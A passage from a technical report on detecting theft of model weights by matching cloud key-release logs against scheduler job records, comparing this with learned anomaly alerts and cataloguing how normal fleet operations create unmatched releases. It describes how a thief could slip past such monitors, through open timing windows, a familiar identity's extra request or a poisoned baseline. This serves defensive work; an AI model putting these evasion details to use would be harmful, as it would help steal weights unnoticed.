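For inference, the key request comes fairly early in the startup. *InstantInfer* (2026) measured startup times of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion weights, 160 seconds for models with around 70 billion, and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion. But much of that time can come after the weights are in memory. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) divides the startup of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, into six steps, and loading the model is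 the third. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* measured a 7-billion-weight model that took 74.3 seconds to start, including 6.9 seconds to load the weights. A developer who set the window by the full startup time would make it wider than necessary.

To quantify the trade-off, let *F*(*w*) be the share of legitimate releases that arrive within *w* minutes of the host's start. The remaining share, 1 − *F*(*w*), sets off false alarms. Suppose the delays follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for long-tailed waiting times, with a median of three minutes and about two thirds of delays between 1.8 and 5 minutes.

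How often a stolen credential can pass the time condition depends on whether the rule compares the host. Assume that replicas start at random times across the fleet, one every ten minutes on average, and that each start opens a window of *w* minutes. If the rule ignores the host, the credential can pass whenever any window is open, which is a fraction 1 − *e*^(−*w*/10) of the day. If the rule includes the host, and each host starts a replica twice a day, the fraction for any one host is only 2*w*/1,440.

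| Window | Legitimate releases that arrive too late | Share of the day with a window open anywhere in the fleet | Share of the day with a window open on one given host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15% | 39% | 0.7% |
| 10 minutes | 0.8% | 63% | 1.4% |
| 15 minutes | 0.06% | 78% | 2.1% |
| 20 minutes | 0.007% | 86% | 2.8% |

In this example, widening the window from five minutes to ten removes about 95 percent of the false alarms. Widening it from 15 minutes to 20 removes only about 6 per 10,000 starts. With host matching, even the wider windows seem to add little risk, because a thief would need access to the right host at the right time. Without host matching, at least one ten-minute window is open for most of the day.

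A theft during an open window can still be noticed, because if the real job also requests the key, there are two releases for one slot and one of them is surplus. To go unnoticed, the thief needs a host whose job has started but won't request the key, perhaps because the job crashed or loaded from a cache. The developer can eliminate some of these cases by closing a slot as soon as the scheduler reports that the start failed.

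Real delays don't follow a lognormal curve exactly, and slow cases tend to cluster. Li and colleagues describe a training job in which more than 1,000 hosts requested the same software package at once. The package server began limiting requests, and an installation that took most hosts about 6 seconds took others up to 90. *HydraServe* (2025) notes that models starting on the same server in an ordinary inference fleet can compete for its network connection. A burst of late releases after a mass restart is therefore weaker evidence of theft than a single late release when few other jobs are starting. Across jobs with more than 1,000 GPUs, the slowest host typically took about 1.5 times as long as the median host to install its software, and in extreme cases four times or more. At four times the median, a five-minute environment setup would take 20 minutes.

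Averages are a poor guide for the same reason. *Characterizing Serverless Workloads* (2026) found a median startup delay of about a hundredth of a second in one of its datasets, with a long tail of slower starts. *Serverless Cold Starts and Where to Find Them* (Joosen, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 11.9 million starts of small programs on Huawei's cloud and found that they took up to seven seconds in one region and up to three in another. Language models take far longer to start, but their delays probably also vary by data center. A developer could choose a high percentile, such as the 99.9th, separately for each model and data center.

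The developer would also have to measure startup time again after each software update. Kabakibo and colleagues timed nine major releases of vLLM with the same model and GPU. The slowest release took more than four times as long to start as the fastest, and startup time halved between versions 0.9 and 0.10. Their formula for predicting startup time from the hardware and the model could help set a new window, though it leaves out delays from remote storage and from starting the software container.

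### Clocks that disagree and entries that arrive late

The two records take their times from different clocks. AWS records the time it completed the key request, according to the machine that handled it. AWS services generally synchronize their clocks through the Network Time Protocol. If the scheduler's clock is 40 seconds fast, a job that starts at 10:00:00 gets a recorded start of 10:00:40. A key release at 10:00:25 would then appear to come before the job started.

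Setting the tolerance *c* to one minute absorbs that error and adds only two minutes to the window. No sensible tolerance can absorb an error of an hour, so the developer needs a separate alarm for clocks that drift. The same alarm would help against an administrator who changes the scheduler's clock so that a window covers the time of a theft.

Late delivery of log entries is a bigger problem than disagreeing clocks. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, an entry arrives about five minutes after the request on average, but AWS does not guarantee this. According to the *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs* on AWS's site for China, entries typically arrive within 15 minutes.

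Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today*, measured CloudTrail's delay for the security company Tracebit by comparing the time of each event with the time its log file appeared. Over a week of activity in Tracebit's own accounts, the average delay was about two and a half minutes and the 99th percentile was just over five minutes. Fewer than one entry in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours. In a region with little activity, almost every entry took five minutes, which suggests that AWS collects events for that long before writing a file. Cox warns that other workloads may look different.

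Failures can cause much longer delays. IsDown's *CloudTrail event delivery delays* (2022) reproduces a notice warning of entries arriving up to four hours late in one of AWS's American regions. According to AWS's *View your log files*, AWS keeps trying to deliver the files for 30 days if a customer's log storage is unreachable. A new file can also contain records from any earlier time, so the program has to use the time in each entry and be ready to revise old results.

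How long to wait depends on which record is late. A late job entry makes a legitimate release look unmatched, as with h9, while a late key-log entry makes a legitimate load look as if it has no release. For missing releases, based on Tracebit's figures, waiting ten minutes would be enough for nearly all entries, and a second check a day later would catch most of the rest.

Waiting is more dangerous with an unmatched release, because a thief may already be copying the weights, and a heavily compressed copy could take about 13 minutes over a one-gigabit connection. If the 11:00 release in the example takes five minutes to reach the program, which then waits 15 minutes for job entries, the alarm sounds at 11:20, but the copy could have finished by about 11:13. The program should therefore report an unknown host immediately and wait only in cases like h9, where the host belongs to the fleet and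 a routine replacement is plausible. It can also use a faster feed such as AWS EventBridge, which delivers events in near real time and can pick out any request that CloudTrail logs. The slower log files could then confirm or correct the first result. Refusing the key would avoid the race between the alarm and the copy, but that requires checking the job before the release.

### Identity, host or job number

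Some developers cannot identify the host in each log entry, and others can do better by giving each start its own number. The program matches the five releases in the example differently depending on what it compares, even if the key and time conditions stay the same.

| The program compares | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Three matches and one surplus between 10:01 and 10:04; the 11:00 release fails on time alone | A stolen credential works from any host while a slot is open |
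| Identity and host | h9 raises an alarm until the late entry arrives; h1's second release is surplus; the 11:00 release fails on host and time | Needs an accurate and prompt list of hosts |
| A unique number for each host start | h9 matches at once if its start has a number; a second use of h1's number is surplus | Depends on who sets the number |

Matching on identity alone avoids a false alarm for h9, but it can't show which of the four releases is the surplus one. If the thief had struck at 10:05 instead of 11:00, the program would have reported two surplus releases without showing that one came from an unknown machine. Autoscaling makes theft even harder to detect. If an approved rule allows up to 200 replicas and only 120 are running, a program that treats the maximum as the allowance would let a thief obtain 80 releases unnoticed. The program should count actual starts instead.

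Matching on the host as well closes most of those slots. But it causes false alarms whenever the scheduler replaces a host before updating its record, which happens often in large fleets. If the key log has only a gateway's address or "AWS Internal", host matching fails and the developer must go back to matching on identity.

If a trusted system issued a unique number to each host start and put it in the credential that the loading program uses, the program could look up the slot directly instead of guessing from the time. A slow start wouldn't cause a false alarm, and the window could stay open until the key was released or the job ended.

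A thief who copies the whole credential also copies its unique number. If the real job has already requested the key, the thief's release is surplus. If it hasn't, the thief's release matches, and the real job's release is surplus when it comes a little later. So it makes sense to keep checking the host even with a unique number, especially if the loading program chooses the number itself.

### Precedents in hospitals and login systems

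Matching log entries to a reason recorded elsewhere has a close precedent in medicine. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) studied a week of log entries from the University of Michigan Health System, covering about 4.5 million times employees used patients' records. The log recorded the employee, patient, time and action, but not the reason, so the researchers looked for reasons in the hospital's other tables. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, for example, the appointment explained why Dr. Dave opened her file.

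Each kind of explanation was a database query that linked the patient to the employee through appointments, orders or other records. Together, the queries explained over 94 percent of the accesses. An access either had such a link or it didn't. The four conditions for a key release work in the same way, with jobs in place of appointments.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds because most accesses were by employees returning to a file they had opened before, and the researchers counted the earlier access as an explanation. For first accesses, the basic queries for appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11 percent. A developer shouldn't copy the rule for repeat accesses, because it would clear anyone who had stolen the credential of a role that had used the key before.

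The study's test of broad and narrow rules is more useful. Fabbri and LeFevre added an equal number of fake accesses to the real log by pairing employees and patients at random. For first visits, the shortest queries, such as one that looks for an appointment between the patient and the employee, explained 34 percent of the real accesses and let through the smallest share of fakes. Longer queries that also accepted an appointment with a colleague explained 73 percent but let through more fakes. With one grouping of colleagues, precision (the share of explained accesses that were real) fell from about 93 percent to 66 percent when the researchers added laboratory, medication and radiology records. A rule that accepted everything would have scored 50 percent, since half the log was fake.

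Matching a key release on identity alone resembles the colleague rule, because it accepts any host in the fleet, not just the one that was supposed to load the model. The hospital results are a good argument for matching on the host too. They don't predict how well the method would catch thieves, who wouldn't choose their targets at random and would try to make their key releases look like part of a real job. But a developer could have more complete data than the hospital researchers did, because it can decide what its own scheduler records.

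*Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and Lefevre, 2013) added diagnoses as a further source of reasons for an access. The system filters out the accesses it can explain, so a compliance officer has fewer suspicious ones to review by hand. Reconciliation would likewise filter out matched releases, leaving fewer to review.

A similar check detects forged logins. Many companies use one login server to confirm employees' identities to other services with a signed statement called a SAML token. An attacker who steals the server's signing key can forge tokens and enter those services without logging in at the server. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Forged SAML Tokens*, part of a public catalogue of attack methods and defenses, recommends looking for SAML logins that have no corresponding entry in the login server's log. Like an unmatched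 key release, a forged login looks normal by itself and is detected only by comparing the two logs.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Forge Web Credentials* also suggests adding custom elements to the tokens for each service and checking for them in that service's access log. A forger who didn't know about the elements would leave them out. A unique job number in a workload's credential could expose a forged credential in the same way, though not a stolen one.

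LogRhythm, a security company that recreated the attack, says the login check is complicated to implement in practice. It discusses two obstacles that also apply to key releases. First, a session token lets a user continue for some time without a fresh SAML token, which causes the same problem as a cached data key. Second, the two logs may use different identifiers for the same user, as Slurm and a cloud key service do.

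## How learned anomaly alerts differ from matching against jobs

Cloud providers and security companies already sell key-service alarms that don't need job records. Most are *learned alerts*, in which software builds a statistical model of past activity and raises an alarm when new activity departs from it. If these alerts could reliably detect weight-key theft, a developer could avoid most of the work of collecting job records and approvals.

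A learned alert tests whether a key release is unusual, while matching tests whether an authorized job explains it. Let *p*(*x*) be the estimated probability of an event *x*, given past activity. A learned alert goes off when *p*(*x*) falls below a threshold. Matching doesn't use *p*(*x*). Its alarm goes off when no authorized job has an open slot for *x*. Thieves often do unusual things, so one theft may set off both alarms. But in a fleet that loads a model 5,000 times a day, an improper release can look ordinary enough that the learned alert misses it. The learned alert may also go off when a developer loads an unreleased model just once, with full approval.

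### Amazon GuardDuty

GuardDuty is AWS's threat detection service. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty introduces new machine learning capability* (2021) announced eight alerts based on a learned model of customers' requests to AWS. Each alert corresponds to a stage of an attack, such as collecting credentials or copying data out.

The model is a variational autoencoder, according to AWS's *How you can use Amazon GuardDuty to detect suspicious activity*. This type of model consists of two neural networks. An encoder compresses an event *x* into a short description *z*, and a decoder tries to rebuild the event from *z*. The standard training method adjusts both networks to raise the right-hand side of this inequality for past events:

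log *p*(*x*) ≥ E[log *p*(*x* | *z*)] − KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The first term on the right is high when the decoder can rebuild the event accurately. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's descriptions, *q*(*z* | *x*), differ more from a simple reference distribution, *p*(*z*), which discourages the encoder from using a separate code for every event. An event unlike past ones is hard to rebuild or needs an unusual description, so it gets a low score.

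GuardDuty's learned model is more flexible than a list of each user's past actions. It can classify a user's first request of a certain kind as normal, perhaps because similar users often make such requests. GuardDuty also considers how relevant an unusual request is to security before raising an alert. AWS does not give the exact score or threshold.

AWS's *Finding details* lists some of the features that GuardDuty compares with the past behavior of both the individual identity and the whole account. These include the network a request came from, the program that sent it and the type of identity behind it. Identities include roles and AWS services, so the model covers workloads as well as people. GuardDuty labels past behavior as frequent (daily to weekly), infrequent (a few times a month) or rare (less than once a month), but AWS doesn't state how long the training period is.

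It is harder to establish whether GuardDuty examines individual Decrypt requests. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* claims that the model evaluates all requests in the account, and AWS's post on the model lists KMS among the services it tracks. *GuardDuty foundational data sources* says that GuardDuty reads CloudTrail's "management events", which AWS says include KMS requests. These sources suggest that GuardDuty receives Decrypt requests from workloads.

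GuardDuty may receive Decrypt events without raising alerts about them. Its alert for unusual credential access covers four named operations that retrieve passwords, stored secrets or database login tokens, but not Decrypt. For the alert about unusual copying of data, AWS gives only examples, which involve storage, snapshots and databases. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Price Reduction* (2020) also announced that GuardDuty would process fewer CloudTrail events to reduce costs. AWS didn't identify the events, though frequent, routine requests like Decrypt would be natural candidates. A developer would have to test whether a single unusual Decrypt request ever produces an alert.

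A different GuardDuty alert is probably more useful against theft. It goes off when someone uses an AWS virtual machine's temporary credential outside AWS or from another AWS account. In the earlier example, where a thief copies a role's credential to a laptop, this alert could catch the theft without any job record.

GuardDuty's newer AI Protection feature monitors people and programs that send prompts to models on two AWS services, Bedrock and SageMaker. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*, it builds a baseline of which models each identity uses, from which addresses and with how many tokens. Its documented alerts don't cover key releases or the loading of weights.

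### Counting requests with CloudWatch

CloudWatch is AWS's service for monitoring measurements such as processor load. It can count successful requests by key and operation, so a developer can see how many Decrypt requests succeeded for one weight key. CloudWatch then predicts a range for that count and can raise an alarm when the actual count falls outside it.

AWS's *Using CloudWatch outlier detection* (2026) describes an algorithm that trains on up to two weeks of data and looks for trends and for hourly, daily and weekly patterns. The customer chooses the width of the expected range and whether to watch for high counts, low counts or both. The width is set in standard deviations, according to AWS's *Operationalizing CloudWatch Anomaly Detection*.

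These counts include Decrypt requests by workloads, but CloudWatch doesn't examine them one by one. AWS's *Monitor KMS keys with Amazon CloudWatch* lists only two ways to divide the count, by key and by operation. Neither identifies the caller, so an alarm can show that a key was used more than expected but not who used it.

Suppose a fleet makes 400 key releases in an average hour. If the releases are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 400, or 20, so a range of two standard deviations on either side of the average runs from 360 to 440. One stolen release would raise the count to 401, and a thief could make up to 40 extra requests in an average hour without pushing the count above the range. Real fleets start replicas in bursts, so the range would probably be wider. Counting works better for a key that is idle every night, because even one release at night might exceed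 the expected range.

AWS promotes per-key counts mainly for controlling costs and finding runaway workflows. In its example, a faulty analytics program causes a large change in the count by reading far more encrypted files than intended, whereas a thief may need only one key release.

### Alerts for Azure

Microsoft Defender for Key Vault is a paid monitoring service for Azure's key vaults. *Alerts for Azure Key Vault* lists alerts for an abnormal number or pattern of operations, and for a user or application that doesn't normally access the vault. Other alerts cover IP addresses that Microsoft considers suspicious and connections through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Several alerts include service principals, the identities that programs use on Azure, so Defender monitors workloads as well as people.

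Microsoft's documentation doesn't give thresholds for the alerts. It mentions a 24-hour period for two of them and no look-back period for the rest. It also doesn't specify whether unwrapping a data key counts as a "key vault operation", so an alert for unusual volume may or may not include key releases.

One Defender alert flags an unusual policy change followed by someone reading a secret from the vault, a sequence that resembles the policy-edit attack Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. But unwrapping a data key is a different operation from reading a secret, so the intruder might not trigger this alert. The broader alert for an unusual pattern of operations could still go off.

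Elastic, whose software stores and searches logs, publishes its Azure rules in full, so their limits are easy to check. Its *Azure Key Vault Excessive Secret or Key Retrieved* rule runs every eight minutes and searches the previous nine minutes of logs. It raises an alert if one user performs at least ten operations of at least two kinds within a minute. The rule uses the same threshold for everyone and doesn't learn what is normal for a given user.

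The other rule, Elastic's *Azure Key Vault Unusual Secret Key Usage* (2025), raises an alert when a combination of user and resource appears for the first time in seven days.

Neither rule would detect a typical weight-key release. Their lists of operations include reading and listing keys, secrets and certificates, but not unwrapping or decryption. Both also require a user principal name, which is normally a person's login name, and a workload with its own identity usually has none. Elastic warns that service accounts may cause false alarms, although the rule's conditions should exclude many of them. A developer could add the unwrap operation and accept workload identities, but the limit of ten operations a minute would then also need to change in a large fleet.

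Palo Alto Networks' *Unusual key management activity* describes a similar first-use alert for AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. The alert trains for 30 days and goes off when a cloud identity performs its first key management operation. A single event can trigger it, but the page doesn't define "key management operation" precisely enough to show whether a Decrypt request counts. Palo Alto Networks rates the alert's severity as "informational", so a busy security team might never investigate it.

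| Alert | Trigger | History used | Decrypt requests by workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDuty's learned model | An improbable request that seems relevant to security | Length not stated | Probably received, but no documented alert names Decrypt |
| CloudWatch | A count outside the expected range | Up to two weeks | Counted by key, without the caller |
| Defender for Key Vault | Unusual volume, pattern, user, application or address | Not stated, except 24 hours for two alerts | Workloads covered; unwrapping not mentioned |
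| Elastic's excessive-retrieval rule | Ten operations of two kinds in a minute | None; the threshold is fixed | Not covered |
| Elastic's rare-identity rule | A new combination of user and resource | Seven days | Not covered |
| Palo Alto's first-use alert | An identity's first key management operation | 30 days | Workloads covered; Decrypt not mentioned |

### Four cases that separate unusual from unauthorized

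If the learned alerts examine weight-key releases and the job record is accurate, the two methods differ most clearly when a release is unusual but authorized, or ordinary but unauthorized.

| Case | Learned alerts | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of a new model | Possible false alarms, or no reliable baseline | Matched |
| One extra release by a familiar identity | Probably no alarm | Surplus or unmatched |
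| Theft while the baseline is forming | The theft may become part of the baseline | Surplus or unmatched from the first extra release |
| Sudden rise in traffic | Volume alarms, possibly for hours | Matched, if every start has a record |

A new model launch is unusual by definition, so Defender or a first-use rule might raise an alert if the model's replicas use a new identity. GuardDuty might not, since its own model can treat some new behavior as normal. If the new model has its own weight key, CloudWatch has no past counts for that key to learn from. According to AWS's *Create Anomaly Detection Alarm*, the expected range can take up to three hours to appear and up to two weeks to become accurate. AWS adds that an alarm treats a missing range as missing data, so a customer who has set missing data to count as normal gets no new alarm until the range appears. The new model could be most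 valuable to a thief during those first weeks. Reconciliation can match the first key release on the first day because it needs the launch's job record rather than past activity.

One extra release by a familiar identity is nearly the opposite case. Suppose a thief inside the fleet's network uses the usual role and program to request the key once more. The request matches thousands of past ones in every feature GuardDuty is known to compare, and it barely changes CloudWatch's count. Reconciliation labels it surplus or unmatched, unless the thief has found an open slot. If the thief instead uses the credential from a laptop outside AWS, the release is unusual as well as unauthorized, and GuardDuty has a good chance of detecting it.

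Learned alerts are known to sometimes miss thefts that begin before or during the alert model's training. According to AWS's documentation, if a stolen credential remains in use from the same outside host, GuardDuty's model comes to treat that use as expected, and alerts for that host stop. If nobody acts on the first alert, there may not be another. Similarly, spikes from the previous 14 days can widen CloudWatch's expected range.

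Reconciliation has no statistical baseline to corrupt, but an engineer can introduce one by accident. Suppose the engineer sets the expected number of key releases per host start from old logs, which usually show two. If a thief's program made the second request, the rule will now allow that extra release every time a host starts. The expected number should come from the design of the loading program, and someone should explain any difference between that design and the logs before changing the rule.

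In the last case, traffic rises suddenly and autoscaling starts 60 replicas in an hour instead of the usual 10. CloudWatch can learn a rise that happens every morning, but AWS says it can't model one-time events such as Black Friday. If the count jumps from 1 to 1,000, AWS expects the expected range to take several hours to adapt, and CloudWatch may raise false alarms in the meantime. Customers can exclude a deployment from future training, but that doesn't prevent an alarm on the day. Reconciliation can still pick out a 61st release that matches none of the 60 replicas, which CloudWatch would show only as part of a large rise.

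### Published detection rates

None of the published test results for these products concerns weight keys. The most prominent figure comes from AWS, which says the new GuardDuty model reduced alerts about unusual account activity by over 50 percent on average while expanding monitoring coverage by over 300 percent. AWS doesn't explain how it measured either number. The drop in alerts also may not mean fewer false alarms, since a model could produce fewer alerts by missing more attacks. AWS says the new alerts are more likely to represent malicious activity, but gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate to support this.

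Tracebit, the security company that also measured the CloudTrail delays discussed earlier, used an attack simulation tool to test GuardDuty against six techniques related to data theft. These included retrieving many stored secrets, and the simulated attacks came through VPN connections from different parts of the world. Tracebit argues that GuardDuty's learned models tend to perform poorly on attacks that do serious damage with few requests. Tracebit has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a different kind of detection, but the conclusion is consistent with how a frequency-based model works. Retrieving many secrets from unfamiliar locations should also be easier to detect than one Decrypt request from inside the fleet.

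The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research organization connected with MITRE, rates Defender's detection of theft from cloud secret stores as "partial". It bases this rating on Defender's ability to detect suspicious access to secrets. The rating is a judgement about coverage, so it doesn't measure how many thefts Defender would catch.

Reconciliation doesn't seem to have a published detection rate for weight keys either. The hospital study by Fabbri and LeFevre can't be used instead, because its fake accesses were random. A fair comparison would replay several weeks of a real fleet's logs through both methods, with improper releases inserted from inside and outside the fleet. The testers would need to include launches and traffic surges, or the learned alerts would look better than they are. They would also need to keep cases where job records were late or missing, because leaving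 them out would make reconciliation look better than it is.

### When each method is worth using

Learned alerts make the most sense for a developer with poor job records. GuardDuty starts analyzing requests as soon as a customer turns it on, without anyone having to link hosts, identities and approvals. It can also detect suspicious activity around a key release that matches an approved job. If a thief works inside such a job, the release looks proper, but the thief may stand out by reading far more files from storage than usual. One GuardDuty alert compares the number of S3 file reads by an identity over 24 hours with that identity's past behavior.

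GuardDuty also helps protect the log that reconciliation needs. AWS says GuardDuty receives a separate stream of events, which a customer's CloudTrail settings don't affect. GuardDuty should therefore still receive KMS requests that an intruder removes from the customer's long-term log. It can also raise an alert when somebody deletes or changes the log's configuration, but AWS gives this alert low severity by default. Tracebit notes that common advice for managing GuardDuty's noise includes ignoring all low-severity alerts, but a developer who relies on reconciliation should make an exception for this one.

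Reconciliation is most useful when the scheduler records every job start and each load requires a new key release. It can then detect a single improper release, even if the requesting identity has a long, normal history. Its alerts also give investigators something specific to check, such as "Host h1 requested the key twice after one start", whereas an unusual count may have hundreds of possible explanations.

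For a frontier developer, using both learned alerts and job matching seems clearly better than using either alone, provided that each can raise an alarm on its own. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss an extra release requested by a familiar identity, and catching such releases is the main reason to build job matching. Learned alerts can also help investigators decide which unmatched releases to examine first, for instance by flagging one from an unfamiliar network.

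A developer could also send the number of unmatched releases to CloudWatch as a custom metric. A sudden jump would suggest that the scheduler's records had stopped arriving, or that someone was requesting keys in bulk. But CloudWatch would also base its expected value on past counts. If a thief made one improper request every night for two weeks, one unmatched release a night could become the expected number, so somebody still has to account for each unmatched release.

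## How normal fleet operation produces unmatched releases

The matching rule depends on an accurate record of host starts. In a busy fleet, that record is often temporarily wrong because machines fail, the scheduler moves work to other hosts, and engineers sometimes start programs by hand. Any of these events can leave a legitimate key release without a matching job.

Several studies measure how often training jobs restart or how serving fleets grow and shrink, both of which can cause mismatches. They don't measure key releases, whose number also depends on how each system loads its weights.

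### One replica, from scaling decision to loaded weights

*Automated Dynamic AI Inference Scaling on HPC-Infrastructure* (2025) describes a system that runs vLLM inside Slurm jobs and monitors how long users' requests wait. In early tests, a wait of more than 5 seconds that lasted for 30 seconds set off an alert, which raised the number of replicas in a database table. Another program checked the table every 15 seconds and started any new replica it listed. If the weights were encrypted, the key log and the job record could disagree at six points:

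1. The alert raises the target from 10 replicas to 11. If the cluster is full, the eleventh may start much later or never. A matching program that treats the target as a list of starts then leaves a slot open for a replica that doesn't exist.
2. The scheduler assigns host h1. If h1 is faulty and h2 takes its place, the release to h2 stays unmatched until the job record changes.
3. The host installs the software and obtains its credential. If this takes too long, the release falls outside the matching window.
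4. The loading program requests the key. If the reply gets lost and the program tries again, the log gains two releases for one load.
5. The weights reach the accelerators. If they came from a cache or from another replica, the load has no release.
6. The program crashes and restarts on the same host. If the scheduler keeps only the first start, the second release is surplus.

### Autoscaling and replicas kept ready

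Demand can change much faster than a replica can load. *BLITZSCALE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows a real trace in which requests rose fivefold within two seconds. The system avoids the delay of reading weights from storage by copying them over the fast internal network, either from accelerators that already run the model or from a host that has a copy in memory. A new replica can therefore have a valid job entry but no key release.

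Zhang and colleagues also tested an older system that kept models in each host's memory for five minutes. Many of its cache misses occurred when several replicas started at once, because more of the hosts they started on lacked a copy of the model. If a host needs the key only after a cache miss, releases will cluster during surges, when the job record is changing fastest.

Some fleets scale far more slowly. The production service in *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) runs between one and eight machines, with cooldowns of 10 minutes after adding capacity and 20 minutes after removing it. These cooldowns prevent the service from stopping a replica during a short lull and reloading the weights soon after. Two fleets with identical traffic could therefore have very different numbers of key releases.

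*Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Alibaba that switches models on a GPU partway through answering requests. In tests, the system served up to seven models per GPU, and in deployment it cut the GPUs needed for a group of models from 1,192 to 213. Each host caches models in its main memory and fetches a model from a remote store only if it isn't already cached. In one example configuration, the cache holds 640 GB, enough for about 25 models of average size for Alibaba's workload.

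If the cache held encrypted weights and the host erased the data key after each load, a GPU that switched models every 10 seconds would request a key 8,640 times a day. The scheduler might show only one long-running job, so the developer would need a separate record of which model the GPU loaded and when.

A different problem is that standby replicas load the weights long before they serve anyone. One comparison system in *CoCoScale* (2026) keeps replicas in a warm pool when demand falls instead of shutting them down, because a fresh start can take up to 241 seconds.

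Suppose a replica loads the weights at 09:00 and starts serving at 14:00. If its job entry begins at 14:00, the release is five hours too early and matches no job. If the replica returns to the pool at 18:00 and serves again at 20:00 with the weights still in memory, the record may show a second start with no release. The developer can avoid both errors by recording the time a replica loads the weights and the time it enters service as separate events.

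A replica may also start before it is visibly needed. *SageServe* (2025) adjusts the number of replicas in several regions based on forecast demand. An investigator who looked only at user traffic might find no reason for a new replica, so the forecasting system has to log its decisions too.

### Deployments, preemptions and replaced hosts

A *rolling deployment* replaces a fleet's replicas a few at a time, so the service keeps running while its software or model changes. By default, Kubernetes lets a deployment run up to 25% more replicas than its target during the change. A fleet of 200 replicas could briefly have 250, while the approved autoscaling rule allows only 200. The 50 extra releases would look unauthorized unless the approval covered the temporary increase.

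*Cap-and-Track* (Novotny, Szeto and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar overlap at Meta, in a system that sends work to several inference fleets. Engineers restart its dispatch programs in steps over hours, and an old program and its replacement can send requests at the same time. Dispatch programs don't load weights, but replicas could overlap in the same way and spread their key releases over several hours.

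If a newly deployed model fails, the developer may have to bring back the old one. The old model's authorization may have ended when the deployment began, in which case the rollback produces key releases for a model that is no longer authorized. A deployment approval should therefore keep the old model authorized until the rollback period ends.

*Preemption* means a cluster takes machines from one piece of work to give them to another. Novotny and colleagues report that one of Meta's fleets, with about 300 replicas, lost replicas to preemption 4,163 times in 16 days, or about 260 times a day. If the fleet replaced each lost replica, preemption alone would have caused about 0.9 starts per replica per day.

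Planned growth was tiny by comparison. Another fleet in the same study expanded four times in three months, adding 43 replicas. A developer who checked key releases only against planned changes in fleet size would be unable to explain most of the releases.

Only 0.0004 percent of requests timed out during the period of the preemptions, so a record of service outages would do little to explain the replacement replicas. The cluster's preemption log would be much better, especially because a preempted machine may disappear before it can send its final log entries.

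A failed host causes the same kind of mismatch as a preempted one, but the job record may not show the replacement, because the scheduler might keep the same job number and change only the host list. If it overwrites the old list, an investigator can no longer tell which host was supposed to request the key at a given time. The developer has to keep a timestamped copy of every version of the list.

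### Retries, regions and emergency work

When a key request times out, the loading program can't distinguish a request that never arrived from a reply that was lost, so it tries again. The retry leaves an extra release in the log only if the reply was lost, because the key service had already released the key once.

A record of the timeout could explain the two entries, but it may not identify the first one. On AWS, the program gets the request identifier from the reply, which never came in this case. On Azure, the program sets the correlation identifier before sending the request, so it could write that identifier to its own log. An investigator could then match both attempts, unless an intruder had taken control of the program.

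Moving work between regions doesn't always require a key. *HACO* (2026) documents that Azure's global deployments can process a request in any region where the model is available, and that Amazon Bedrock can also route requests across regions. A replica already running in the second region can answer immediately, but if the extra traffic lasts, autoscaling may add replicas there and remove them in the first region.

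If a developer uses a separate weight key and log in each region, then when traffic moves to a second region, the new releases will appear in that region's log, for a key that the original job entry doesn't list. A program that reads only the first region's log will report loads with missing releases. *HACO* notes that Bedrock customers can see in CloudTrail which region handled a request. That could confirm that traffic moved, but the developer would still need the second region's scaling record to match each release.

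Emergency work is the hardest case. If the scheduler fails, an engineer may log in to several hosts and start replicas by hand to keep the service running. The resulting key releases are legitimate, but they match no job record because the scheduler was down. An insider stealing the weights could leave identical entries. There don't seem to be published figures on how often AI developers start jobs by hand in emergencies, or on how often key requests time out and are repeated.

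### A fleet with 4,000 key releases a day

An invented fleet shows how these causes add up. It has 1,000 replicas, and each starts four times a day on average. Every replica runs on one host, which requests the key once per start. The daily number of releases is therefore

replicas × starts per replica × hosts per replica × releases per host start = 1,000 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4,000.

The starts could have the following causes:

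| Cause | Starts per day |
|---|---|
| Autoscaling as demand rises | 2,000 |
| One rolling deployment of the whole fleet | 1,000 |
| Replacement after preemption | 900 |
| Crashes and failed hosts | 100 |

The preemption figure is close to Meta's rate, and the other figures are illustrative. A fleet with fixed capacity and weekly deployments would have far fewer starts.

The formula doesn't include the number of user requests. If each replica answers one request per second, the fleet handles 86.4 million requests a day. At two per second, the same fleet handles 172.8 million, but the number of key releases stays at 4,000. A second deployment on a quiet day adds 1,000 releases even with no additional users.

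The number of requests can diverge widely from the number of starts. In Meta's figures, one fleet received four times its average number of requests in the busiest hour over three months. Serving them all immediately would have taken at least 99 GPUs, according to Novotny and colleagues, but the fleet never had more than 45 because less urgent requests could wait in a queue. More traffic leads to more starts when autoscaling responds to it, but how many more depends on the scaling rule and on how long users can wait.

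This is why we can't get the number of starts from published traffic data. *TokenScale* (2025) uses traces from Azure and a collection called BurstGPT, which contain the arrival times and lengths of requests. Xiang and colleagues report 167.6 million requests to 779 models at Alibaba, but these totals also don't show how often a replica loaded.

*A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) analyzes 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models and records which replica handled each request. The first appearance of a replica's identifier could suggest a new start, but counting first appearances would miss replicas that loaded the weights and never served a request, as well as restarts under the same identifier. A developer therefore needs to count starts in its own fleet.

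Larger models produce more releases if each replica spans several hosts and every host requests the key. With four hosts per replica, the same 4,000 replica starts produce 16,000 releases a day. A single failed host may also force all four to load the weights again, which produces four more releases. If one host instead requests the key and passes the decrypted weights to the other three, the total falls back to 4,000. Investigators might therefore have four times as many entries to examine when hosts don't share the weights.

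### Large training runs and their restarts

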